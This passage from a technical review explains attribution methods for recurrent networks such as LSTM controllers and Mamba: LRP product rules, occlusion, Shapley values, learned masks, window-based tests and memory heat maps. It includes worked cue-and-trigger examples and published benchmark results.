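For terms of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 2, the shares are 3 and −1, and the negative share marks an input that reduced the result. If the terms nearly cancel, the shares become very large. For example, with terms of 1.01 and −1, a relevance of 1 splits into 101 and −100. The small constant $\epsilon$ limits this by keeping the denominator away from zero, but some relevance is lost. The bias $b$ counts as one of the terms, but its share is not passed back any further because the bias has no input. The scores on the heat map therefore need not add up to the action. At a tanh or sigmoid, which has one input and one output, the relevance passes through unchanged.

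The cell state is also a sum, of a new write and what is left of the old content. Applying the rule at every step back to step $k$ gives, for each unit,

$$R(i_k z_k) = \frac{\big(\prod_{j=k+1}^{T} f_j\big)\, i_k z_k}{c_T}\;R(c_T).$$

Each write receives a share of the relevance equal to the fraction of the current cell value it still makes up. Arras and colleagues' conclusion that only the latest steps receive credit unless the forget gates equal one is true only if later steps keep writing to the cell, because otherwise $c_T$ shrinks along with the old write. With a forget gate of 0.95, a cue of 1 shrinks to 0.006 after 99 steps. If the network has written nothing since, the cue still receives all of the cell's relevance, but a single write of 0.1 at the last step would receive 94% of it.

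The formula simplifies the LSTM by treating the candidate $z_k$ as depending only on the current input. In a full LSTM, some of the candidate's relevance goes back to the previous hidden state and re-enters the cell from there. The formula also assumes that the forget gate receives no relevance when it multiplies the old content, which needs justification.

### Dividing a product

Every step of an LSTM contains three products of a gate and a signal: the input gate times the candidate, the forget gate times the old cell state, and the output gate times the squashed cell state. Gradient × input assigns the whole product to each factor, since for $p = gs$ both $g\,\partial p/\partial g$ and $s\,\partial p/\partial s$ equal $gs$, so the total would double at every gate. Arras and colleagues compare four rules that conserve the total, where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the values of the gate and the signal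 before squashing.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ |
| Half | $R_p/2$ | $R_p/2$ |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R_p$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_g+z_s}R_p$ |
| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_p$ |

Signal-take-all comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), which points out that the gate still affects how much relevance the signal receives, though the gate itself receives none. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product receives little relevance from the layer above.

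The 2019 chapter supports the rule with a Taylor expansion. It approximates the relevance of the product as

$$\hat R_p(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,c_p,$$

with $c_p$ constant, and expands this around a nearby point where it is zero. The sigmoid never reaches zero, so the tanh has to, and the nearest such point leaves $z_g$ as it is and sets $z_s$ to 0. The gate's first-order term contains the factor $z_g - z_g$ and vanishes. The signal's term is $\sigma(z_g)\,z_s\,c_p$, which is close to the full relevance when $z_s$ is small and would equal it exactly if the network used the identity or a rectifier in place of the tanh.

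This argument depends heavily on the fact that a sigmoid never quite reaches zero. But a gate at 0.02 blocks nearly everything, so a closed gate is as natural a starting point for an explanation as an absent signal. The zero point of the expansion plays the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients, and choosing the nearest zero point means measuring what the signal added, given the gate.

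In the cue-and-trigger example, signal-take-all passes the whole relevance of 0.353 to the cell state and none to the output gate. Nothing entered the cell at steps 2 to 20, so the cue at step 1 receives all of it. The trigger gets 0, as it did under integrated gradients with a baseline that already contained the trigger. Gradient × input gave the cue only 0.32 because it used the slope of the tanh, which LRP ignores.

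| Rule | Cue | Trigger | Bias of the output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0.353 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.177 | 0.353 | −0.177 |
| Proportional | 0.031 | 0.644 | −0.322 |

Under the half rule, the gate receives a relevance of 0.177. Its value before squashing is $-3.89 + 7.78 = 3.89$, where the first term is the bias and the second comes from the trigger, so the epsilon rule gives the trigger twice the gate's relevance, 0.354, and the bias −0.177. The heat map leaves out the bias, so its two visible scores add up to 0.53. The proportional rule is worse, because it compares two numbers that have no common scale. At step 19, when the gate's value before squashing is −3.89, the proportional rule gives the cue a negative share of a small positive action that came entirely from the cue.

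### Arithmetic and film reviews

Arras and colleagues tested the rules on their adding and subtracting LSTMs, each with 17 trainable parameters. The input had two columns, with the two numbers to be added or subtracted, $n_a$ and $n_b$, in the second and all the others in the first. Since the right answer is $n_a + n_b$ or $n_a - n_b$, the relevance of each of these numbers should follow its value, with the sign reversed for the number subtracted. The table gives the correlations between relevance and value in percent, and the percentage of all relevance that fell on the time steps of $n_a$ and $n_b$.

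| Method | Addition: $n_a$, $n_b$ | On the two steps | Subtraction: $n_a$, $n_b$ | On the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.95 | 98.5, −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Half | 29.0, 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7, −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Proportional | 0.8, 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1, −8.4 | 15.0 |
| Gradient × input | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9, −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Setting one step to zero | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0, −69.0 | 25.4 |

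Signal-take-all did very well, but the task suited it. Arras and colleagues put the relevant numbers in a separate column instead of marking them with an extra input, because they thought it was unclear how much relevance a marker should get. A marker tells the network when to use a number, much as the trigger tells the controller when to use the cue, so the test leaves out the case where signal-take-all is most doubtful. The rule also did worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, and LSTM controllers on real machines have hundreds of units. The researchers take the decline as a sign that the gates had begun to store the numbers' values.

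The second test used an LSTM that sorted film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences and had the network classify what was left. If the network had classified a sentence correctly before the deletions, they started with the words most relevant to the correct class, so a good ranking would make accuracy fall quickly. Signal-take-all performed as well as the best methods not based on LRP and better than gradient × input. The half, proportional and absolute rules were hardly better than deleting words at random. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also found LRP with signal-take-all to be among the best methods for a network that had to match verbs to their subjects.

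### The moneybag

A third experiment reversed the ranking. In a simulated corridor, an agent moves left or right and can pick up a moneybag and coins. Coins count only if the agent already has the moneybag, and the reward comes at the end of the episode. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict this reward from the sequence of states and actions, and used LRP to divide the prediction among the steps. In the episode they show, signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag. The half and proportional rules gave relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it.

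The network had learned to store the fact that the agent had the moneybag and to use it to open the input gate of a second unit, which counted coins. The moneybag, like the trigger, therefore affected the prediction only through a gate.

The trigger's score of 0 is correct as an account of where the action's content came from, because everything in the cell came from the cue. But an engineer often wants to know why a controller acted at one moment and not earlier, and the map is misleading for that purpose. The cue gets the whole action at both steps, 0.008 at step 19 and 0.353 at step 20, and neither map explains the increase. Conservation makes this omission harder to notice, because the scores add up to the full action.

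If the gates only regulate the signal, giving them zero relevance is a choice about which question to ask. If they also store information, as they seem to have done in the larger arithmetic networks, signal-take-all leaves out part of the content and fails even at the question it was designed to answer. In a full LSTM, every sensor feeds all three gates as well as the candidate, but the rule counts only the route through the candidate, so a sensor that acts mainly through the gates will look unimportant on every map.

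### Cells built for LRP

The moneybag network was not a standard LSTM. Arras and colleagues had changed the cell so that relevance would take a simpler route:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z), & i_t &= \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + b_i),\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1}, & h_t &= a_h \tanh(c_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

The cell has no forget gate, so old writes keep their full size. The candidate is always positive, so writes cannot cancel each other, which avoids the very large shares that the epsilon rule gives when terms nearly cancel. Measurements enter only through the candidate, and the input gate receives only the previous hidden state. Without an output gate, later inputs can't hide or reveal what earlier ones stored. Biases between −1 and −5 keep the cell from filling up when nothing important is happening. An even simpler version also drops the input gate and divides its relevance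 without any products.

Arras and colleagues expect that such a network may need more memory cells to solve the same task. Its cell values can only grow, which suits an episode that ends, but in a controller that runs for hours at 100 steps a second they would eventually reach the flat part of the tanh. Like Ismail and colleagues' input-cell attention, it is also a new network, so it cannot explain the decisions of one already in use.

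### Redistributing a reward

The modified cell comes from work on a different problem, speeding up reinforcement learning when the reward arrives long after the actions that led to it. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) train an LSTM to predict an episode's total reward, work out how much each step contributed to the prediction, and give the agent that amount as its reward for that step. In the video game Bowling, where the reward comes only at the end of the episode, this moved the reward to the earlier actions that steered the ball. Their agent learned faster than a standard algorithm in 32 of 52 Atari games and had the higher final score in 29.

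These heat maps explain a prediction about the episode, not the controller's choice of action. The agent's own network may have no memory. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward over the steps does not change the best policy if the total stays the same, so a poor map slows learning without changing its goal. A poor explanation of an action has no such safeguard and may lead an engineer to repair the wrong part of the controller.

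Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered LRP and integrated gradients but preferred a simpler method, which scores each step by the change in predicted reward from the step before. The other two methods use later events to score earlier ones, which makes the redistributed reward more variable. The simpler method credits each step with what it revealed about the outcome, so the scores depend on how often events occur. Suppose the reward equals the action at step 20 in the worked example, and the cue and the trigger each occur independently in half of all episodes. A perfect predictor's estimate starts at 0.090, rises to 0.180 when the cue appears and to 0.353 when the trigger does, so the cue gets a score of 0.090 and the trigger 0.173. If the trigger occurred in nine episodes out of ten, the cue would get 0.159 and the trigger 0.035. The controller is identical in the two cases, so these scores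 can't describe how it computes its action.

Researchers still use the method. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) implements it with a 16-unit LSTM that has no forget or output gate, and *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the same principle to segments of a language model's written reasoning.

### Newer gated networks

LRP has since spread to other gated networks, and the rule for products has changed. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that signal-take-all is the same as gradient × input with the gate held constant, which makes it easy to add to existing software. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) calls signal-take-all a widely adopted strategy and uses it for a GRU memory. *RelP* (2025) and *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) instead use the half rule for the gates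 in language models.

The clearest comparison comes from Mamba, a recurrent network whose memory follows $h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t$, with coefficients that depend on the input, much as an LSTM's gates do. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) hold these coefficients constant, which amounts to signal-take-all. For the gate that multiplies the memory's output, they tried both signal-take-all and the half rule. They masked inputs from most to least relevant, then from least to most relevant, and measured the gap between the two effects on the output. The half rule scored 1.978 on film reviews and 4.715 on images, compared with 1.577 and 3.592 when the gate was held constant.

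This need not contradict the LSTM results. Mamba's output gate can be negative and can grow without bound, while an LSTM's is a sigmoid limited to values between 0 and 1, so Mamba's gate is better able to carry content of its own. The best rule seems to depend on what a network's gates do, and results from one architecture are weak evidence about another.

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, avoid choosing between gate and signal in advance. They explain the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a reference input. If $a$ and $b$ are the two factors of a product, $a^0$ and $b^0$ their reference values and $\Delta$ the change from reference to actual value, then

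$$R_a = b^0\Delta a + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0\Delta b + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

Each factor gets the effect of its own change plus half of the effect that required both. In the worked example, with a reference of zeros, the cue gets 0.180 and the trigger 0.173. The bias gets nothing because it does not differ from the reference. If the reference already contains the trigger, the cue gets 0.353 and the trigger 0, the same result as signal-take-all gives. The choice implicit in the older rule becomes an explicit choice of reference, which can be stated in a caption.

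The choice of reference image and propagation rule can change a heat map substantially. Kakati and Puhan tested their method on a Mamba network that classifies images by scanning them as sequences. Heat maps made with a black reference image and with one of average colour had a rank correlation of only 0.11, although both conserved total relevance exactly. In one variant, they changed only the rule for carrying relevance back through the memory. This also conserved the total, but the new map's correlation with the original was 0.54.

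Conservation doesn't guarantee that relevance reflects causal effect either. When Kakati and Puhan used random noise as the reference, the relevance that passed through the memory equaled 30% of the output difference. But when they stopped the memory from carrying forward differences from the reference, the output rose by 29% of the output difference instead of falling.

Readers also need to check what an applied paper means by "LRP". *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) predicts how long a machine part will last. Its version of LRP skips the LSTM's internal steps and divides relevance among the input features by the size of their weights alone, so each feature gets the same share in every recording, whatever the gates did.

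## Removing or replacing past inputs

An analyst can also find out what a past measurement contributed by changing it, running the controller again and comparing the two actions. This requires no access to the network's weights, and it captures the effect of large changes, which gradients can miss. However, the analyst has to choose a replacement value, and that choice can determine the result.

### Occlusion

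Occlusion replaces one input with a baseline value $b$ and scores the input by how much the action falls:

$$O_{k,d} = a_T(x) - a_T(x \text{ with } x_{k,d}=b)$$

The rerun starts from the memory recorded just before step $k$, uses the replacement at step $k$, and continues to step $T$ with all other measurements unchanged. The LSTM computes new cell and hidden states at each of these steps, so the change can reach the action through both the cell and the gates.

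In the worked example, setting the cue to 0 leaves the cell empty. The action at step 20 falls from 0.353 to 0, so the cue scores 0.353. Setting the trigger to 0 keeps the output gate nearly closed and the action falls to 0.007, so the trigger scores 0.346, far more than its saliency of 0.055. The two occlusion scores add up to 0.699, almost twice the action, because each input gets nearly all the credit for an effect that needed both. Occlusion gives too little credit when either of two inputs would be enough. If a machine has two sensors for the same speed and the controller needs only one, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero.

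After changing a past input, the software has to recompute the memory for the later steps. If it alters the cue but keeps the recorded memory, the action stays at 0.353 and the cue scores 0. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) point out in *TimeSHAP* that a popular explanation method has this fault when applied to a recurrent network, because it changes only the current input. One way around this is to treat the whole memory as one extra input, which gives it a single score. That score shows that the past mattered but not which part of it.

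An analyst can also hold only the hidden states at their recorded values and let the cell state change. After step $k$, the gates and candidates stay as they were, and the change travels only along the direct path. Holding the hidden states fixed makes no difference in the worked example, because the hidden state does not feed back. In a full LSTM, comparing the resulting score with the score from a complete rerun shows how much of the effect depended on later gates and candidates.

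Occlusion is slow for a single map but efficient for a whole episode. A map of the loader's ten seconds of driving takes one rerun for each of its 4,000 squares, averaging 500 steps each. Each rerun gives the change in every action after step $k$, so the same 4,000 reruns fill in the maps for all 1,000 actions. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each action.

### Shapley values

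Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect among the inputs that produced it. Let $v(S)$ be the action when the inputs in the set $S$ have their real values and all others are at the baseline. With $n$ inputs in total, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

This is the change in the action when input $i$ goes from its baseline value to its real value, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could change. The worked example has only two nonzero inputs, so four runs are enough with a baseline of zeros.

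| Inputs at their real values | Action at step 20 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Cue | 0.007 |
| Trigger | 0 |
| Both | 0.353 |

The cue contributes 0.007 if it is added first and 0.353 if it is added second, for an average of 0.180. The trigger contributes 0 if added first and 0.346 if added second, for an average of 0.173. The two averages add up to the action, as did the integrated gradients values of 0.175 for the cue and 0.178 for the trigger. The two methods rank the inputs differently, but the differences are too small for either ranking to mean much.

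With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ sets to run, or about a million for twenty time steps. KernelSHAP instead runs a random sample of the sets. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which inputs were present, weighting the runs so that the coefficients approximate the Shapley values. Bento and colleagues extended this method to whole sequences in *TimeSHAP*, which can score time steps, features, or single squares of the grid. It uses each feature's average in the training data as the baseline.

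*TimeSHAP* groups old steps together to save computation. The algorithm draws a boundary just before the latest step and treats everything older as one input and the rest as another, which takes only four runs. It moves the boundary back one step at a time until the value of the older group falls below a threshold. The steps in that group then share a single score.

Bento and colleagues tested grouping on 1,000 sequences of bank activity that a GRU had flagged as fraud. It cut the average length from 182 events to 33 and raised the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation within 32,000 runs from 10% to 58%. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.71 times their mean without grouping and 0.98 times with it, so sampling error could still make two maps of the same sequence differ noticeably.

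The grouping relies on old inputs having little effect, which is often untrue in the cases where a controller's memory is interesting. It would save no computation in the worked example, because the cue is at the first step and every group of older inputs contains it. It can also hide old inputs whose effects cancel, because the algorithm checks only the value of the group as a whole.

In the fraud data, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average, and earlier events for the rest. In one sequence the current transaction contributed 0.001, while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A method that held the memory fixed would have missed the earlier event's contribution.

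*TimeSHAP* explains the last output of a sequence, but a controller produces an output at every step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends it to explain each output from all the steps before it. Computation time would limit its use on a running machine. In a comparison in *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), *TimeSHAP* took 2.0 seconds per explanation with a budget of 50 model queries, and a method that scores groups of features over segments of time took 0.47 seconds. The loader's controller takes 47 actions in 0.47 seconds.

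### Learned masks

A learned mask is the result of a search for a small set of inputs whose removal has a large effect. The mask has a value $m_t$ between 0 (replace the input) and 1 (keep it) for every step. The search minimises

$$\lambda_1\sum_t(1-m_t)+\lambda_2\sum_t|m_{t+1}-m_t|+s\big(m\odot x+(1-m)\,b\big),$$

where $s$ is the network's output. The first term penalises removing too much, and the second keeps the mask smooth over time so that it can't exploit quirks of the network with scattered deletions.

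This version comes from van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*. Their LSTM sorted single heartbeats, each 216 time steps long, into four types with 80.3% accuracy, and $s$ was its score for the correct type. They found that the learned mask lowered this score more than occlusion or saliency did, after correcting for how much of the input each method removed. This test favours the mask, because the search optimises the mask to lower the score. Comparing the results with medical knowledge gives more independent evidence. In heartbeats from patients with pacemakers, the mask highlighted the narrow spike from the device, while occlusion highlighted a different part of the beat.

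The mask's advantage has not appeared in every test. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Dynamask, a later learned-mask method, on a transformer that classifies heart traces. Dynamask scored 0.328 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while integrated gradients scored 0.418. Controllers also have several inputs per step, and van der Westhuizen and Lasenby found their own pictures too convoluted to interpret for intensive-care recordings with many signals.

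For a controller, $s$ could be the action. In the worked example, with $\lambda_1=0.1$ and no smoothness term, the best mask removes the cue and keeps the trigger. Removing the cue already brings the action to 0, so also removing the trigger would add a penalty for no benefit. The heat map would show a bright cue and a dark trigger, although the action depended on both. A dark square on a learned mask therefore means only that removing that input was unnecessary in the search.

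### Outputs on growing prefixes

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby also recorded the LSTM's classification after every time step, as if the heartbeat had ended there. This needs no extra runs, because an LSTM can produce an output at each step. The network first classified every heartbeat as normal, the most common type. In all the examples they show, it switched to the correct type only at the end.

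Such a plot shows when the output changed but not which inputs were responsible. The last few samples may have been decisive, or they may have completed a pattern that began much earlier. For a controller, the output after each prefix is the action it took at that step, so the plot is just a record of its actions. In the worked example, the jump in this record at step 20 points clearly to the trigger but does not show that the cue mattered. Relevance propagation with signal-take-all produced the reverse.

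### Choosing a replacement

Replacing a measurement with zero does not necessarily remove information. For the loader, a steering angle of zero means the machine is going straight, so occlusion with zeros compares the actual action with the action for a straight path. As with gradient × input, an input that is already zero always scores zero.

The average is not a neutral replacement either. Suppose that in the worked example half of all episodes have a trigger at step 20. The average is then 0.5, a value the trigger never takes. It half opens the output gate, so the trigger scores 0.173 instead of 0.346. If every episode has a trigger at that step, the average is 1 and the trigger scores 0.

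The effect of the replacement value varies between experiments. Zheng and colleagues replaced the tenth of inputs that a map ranked highest and measured how well the classifier still performed. With Dynamask's maps for brain recordings, the classifier scored 0.816 with averages and 0.361 with zeros. For a dataset of physical activities, the scores were 0.778 and 0.777. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found only small differences between zeros and averages across its classifiers and datasets. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) suggests that large gaps may occur because a classifier has learned to associate a value such as zero with one class. Replacing inputs with that value then adds evidence for that class instead of only removing evidence. An analyst can check for this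 by drawing the map with two or three replacement values.

Even a sensible replacement value can create an input unlike anything in the training data. A robot's knee angle might read 30.0, 30.1, 30.2 and 30.3 degrees at intervals of a hundredth of a second. If zero replaces the third reading, the knee seems to straighten completely and bend again within two hundredths of a second. The LSTM's reaction may reflect how it handles a faulty sensor much more than how it uses the knee angle in ordinary walking. Replacing one feature can also make it inconsistent with another. If we replace the loader's steering angle but not its rate of change, for example, the inputs describe a movement that can't happen.

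### Replacements from a model of the data

One reply is to train a second network that generates plausible replacements. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, use a recurrent generator that predicts the measurements at step $t$ from everything before. Their method, FIT, keeps the real values of a chosen set of features $S$ at step $t$ and draws the other features from the generator. It scores the set by how much of the latest change in the network's prediction these features can explain:

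$$I(S,t)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1})\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\big)$$

KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. The first term is the total change in the prediction at step $t$, and the second is the part of that change that remains unexplained when only the features in $S$ are known.

The evidence for FIT is mixed. On a simple simulated task, where a spike in one of three signals changed the label, it scored 0.866 on a combined measure of precision and recall. Occlusion with random noise scored 0.894, and occlusion with values drawn from the feature's own data scored 0.932. On a harder task with hidden states, FIT scored 0.171 and the two kinds of occlusion scored 0.023 and 0.025. However, the researchers counted an input as important only at the moment the hidden state changed, although the label depended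 on that input at every step. This definition favours methods that detect changes and lowers the scores of maps that stay bright for as long as the input matters.

Tests on hospital data avoid this problem. Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the 50 observations that each method ranked highest for each patient and measured how much the network's accuracy at predicting deaths fell, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. Accuracy fell by 0.133 when they used FIT's ranking and by 0.095 when they used noise occlusion's. For predicting treatments, the drops were 0.050 for FIT and 0.058 for noise occlusion, a difference within the margin of error.

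A more serious limitation for LSTM controllers is that FIT scores an observation only by its effect on the prediction at the same step. In the worked example, it would score the cue by its effect on the action of 0.015 at step 1 and miss its effect at step 20. The FIT paper left delayed effects to future work, but the scores of Leung and colleagues include them.

In 2026, Zheng and colleagues combined a learned mask with a generator. One network selects the inputs to keep, and another turns them into a complete series that resembles the training data. On the heart traces, the method scored 0.660, about twice Dynamask's 0.328. They tested it only on transformer classifiers. The explanation also depends on the two added networks, and an error in either can be mistaken for a property of the classifier.

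Smooth measurements create a dilemma that a better generator can't resolve. If the third knee reading is 30.2 degrees, a realistic replacement is about the same. The action hardly changes, so the reading scores close to zero, as does every other reading in the series. The map is dark everywhere, even if the controller depends heavily on the knee angle. An unrealistic replacement produces a brighter map but tests a situation that never occurs.

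### Windows instead of single steps

Replacing a whole stretch of readings avoids this problem, because the neighbouring readings that carried the same information change too. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2022) presents TIME, a method that swaps a feature's readings in a window with those from the same window of another recording and measures how much the model's error rises on average. The values inside the window are then a real piece of signal, although there may be a jump at either end.

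TIME first exchanges the feature's entire series to test whether the feature matters. It then finds the longest stretch at the beginning and the longest at the end that it can exchange with almost no effect, and reports what lies between them as the important window. Finally, it shuffles the readings inside that window. If the error does not rise, the model uses the values but not their order. Statistical tests at each stage limit false findings.

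For controllers, the order test could distinguish an LSTM that responds to the average speed error over the last second from one that responds to whether the error is growing. But shuffling also makes a smooth signal jagged, so a rise in error after shuffling could be a reaction to the jaggedness rather than to the lost order.

Sood and Craven compared TIME with other methods on 100 synthetic datasets, each with ten features over twenty steps. Five of the features were relevant.

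| What the method changes | Relevant features found | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, exchanged between recordings | 93.0% | 3.7% |
| Single steps, exchanged between recordings | 83.6% | 16.4% |
| Single steps, set to zero | 67.6% | 32.4% |
| Single steps, set to random values | 64.4% | 35.6% |

The first two rows differ mainly in the use of windows, and the second and third in the replacement, so both seem to matter. The comparison somewhat favors TIME, which assumes that each feature has one continuous window of importance, because Sood and Craven built their synthetic models that way. A controller that uses one reading of a feature from three seconds ago and another from the last tenth of a second would violate this assumption.

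TIME also describes a model's behaviour over many recordings rather than explaining a single action. The recordings have to be aligned, so that step 40 is the same stage of the task in each, as it might be in repeated runs of one manoeuvre. TIME measures error against known correct answers, which usually do not exist for a controller's actions, so an analyst would have to measure the change in the action instead.

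Windows also work for explaining single outputs. Several methods compute Shapley values for segments of the series instead of single steps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), a review, describes WindowSHAP, which uses windows of fixed length or makes them shorter where the scores are high. *ShapeX* (2025) cuts the series around characteristic shapes. These more elaborate ways of choosing segments may not help much. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* compared eight ways of cutting a series and found that the number of segments mattered more than the method, and that equal-length segments did as well as the others or better.

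Grouping the readings before calculating Shapley values also saves time. *ShaTS* (2025), which explains alarms from industrial sensors, computes one value for each sensor over the whole window. The usual alternative, scoring every reading and adding up the scores afterwards, soon became too slow for real-time use as the windows grew longer.

### Order and delay

Replacing values leaves every other measurement at its original time, so it can't show whether timing mattered. *ReX* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives an example from an LSTM that classifies sentences as positive or negative. An existing method identified the words "never" and "fails" as decisive both in "He never fails in any exam", which the LSTM classified as positive, and in a sentence about someone who never attends lectures and so fails, which it classified as negative. The difference was that the two words were next to each other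 only in the first sentence.

Liu and Zhang's remedy is to delete and swap steps as well as replace them, and to let the explanation refer to the order of inputs and the distance between them. With these changes, KernelSHAP's explanations of the LSTM correctly predicted its output 86% of the time, up from 64%.

In the worked example, deleting a step can show an effect that replacing it with zeros cannot. The steps between the cue and the trigger contain only zeros, so setting them to zero changes nothing. But they also let time pass, and if one is deleted, the forget gate shrinks the cue 18 times instead of 19 and the action rises from 0.353 to 0.370. On a real machine, deleting a step also makes smooth signals jump slightly and seem to move faster, which may cause part of the effect.

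### Exoskeleton sensors and a chemical plant

Recent applications of SHAP to LSTMs in engineering mostly concern networks that recognise a situation rather than choose an action. In *Deep Learning for Human Locomotion Analysis in Lower-Limb Exoskeletons*, Coser, Tamantini and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM to recognise five kinds of terrain, such as stairs and ramps, from half a second of motion data. It was 94% accurate on people who were not in the training data. An exoskeleton could use the result to adjust its assistance, but the LSTM does not move the legs itself.

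The researchers calculated SHAP scores for each axis of the motion sensors on the foot, shank, thigh and trunk. The foot sensor had the most influence and the trunk sensor the least. They then retrained the networks with fewer sensors, adding them in order of their scores, and found that three were enough to match the accuracy of all four. Retraining is stronger evidence than the scores alone because it shows directly what a network can do without the fourth sensor. But the chart of scores has no time axis, so it can't show whether the LSTM relied on the moment the foot landed or on the swing before it.

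*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* compares SHAP with integrated gradients on its LSTM fault classifier. The LSTM only monitors the simulated plant, which a separate control system runs. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied, both methods scored the same three variables highest: the reactor temperature, the temperature of the cooling water leaving the reactor, and the flow of cooling water.

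The two methods disagreed when the composition of the feed varied. Integrated gradients again ranked the cooling water's temperature and flow highest, while SHAP's top variables were the compressor's work and the temperature of the cooling water leaving the separator. The paper suggests that SHAP may be more informative here, because its top variables had deviated further from normal operation and large deviations tend to be close to the cause of a fault. But this reasoning concerns the plant rather than the LSTM, which recognised the fault with 99% accuracy and could have done so from how the control system adjusted the reactor's cooling. Replacing each pair of variables with readings from normal operation and rerunning the LSTM would test more directly which ones it used.

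Both methods average their scores over time, so a variable that mattered briefly at the start can get the same score as one that mattered a little throughout. The scores therefore can't show how long the LSTM remembered the first signs of the fault.

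## Heat maps of the controller's memory

A recording of the memory, with one row per unit and one column per time step, can show how long a trace of an event lasts, which time-averaged scores can't. It needs no baseline, replacement values or extra runs. For an LSTM, the analyst has to choose whether to record the cell state or the hidden state. In the cue-and-trigger example, the cell state's row fades evenly, while the hidden state's row is almost blank for nineteen steps and lights up at step 20.

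### From text to game agents

The best-known early pictures of this kind show LSTMs processing text. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They coloured each character by the value of $\tanh(c)$ in a single cell, giving one row of a heat map along the text. One cell started high on each new line and decayed with every character, so it tracked line length. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back over only 100.

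Karpathy and colleagues also recorded the gates' values. Some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells kept old content for very long periods. No cell had an output gate that stayed open or closed throughout. The same stored value could therefore reach the output at one character and not at another, while the heat map showed both characters in the same colour.

An analyst can easily label the rows when there is text to read beside them. In one test of the visualisation tool *LSTMVis* (2016), which used an artificial language of nested parentheses, labelling was easier still because the LSTM's states changed mostly at the parentheses. A game agent or robot has no such text, so the analyst has to compare the rows with a video or a record of events.

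### The memory of a Doom player

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents a tool for this comparison and tries it on an agent that plays a version of the video game Doom. The agent sees only the image in front of it. It loses 8 points of health every 8 steps, gains 20 from each health pack and loses 30 from each poison vial. An episode ends when the agent's health runs out or after 525 steps. The agent's memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with 512 components. The GRU is similar to the LSTM, but it has one state vector instead of two and no output gate, so the action layer receives the whole memory at every step.

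The full grid has 512 rows and 525 columns, or 268,800 squares. Blue means a negative value, orange a positive value and grey a value near zero. The network's row order is arbitrary, so the tool can sort the rows by several scores.

| Sorting | Score of unit $i$ | Rows at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | $\sum_t \lvert h_{t,i}\rvert$ | Strongly coloured for much of the episode |
| Change | $\sum_t \lvert h_{t,i}-h_{t+1,i}\rvert$ | Changing a great deal from step to step |
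| Stable | Reverse of change | Changing very little |
| Similar | Gap between the unit's mean in a chosen interval and its overall mean | Unusual during that interval |

Analysts can choose the interval on the time axis or on a map of the agent's path. They can also select a cluster in a two-dimensional plot that places similar memory states close together. The simulator also supplies values such as the agent's health and whether a health pack is in view. Analysts can drag the curves of these values over the grid to look for matching rows.

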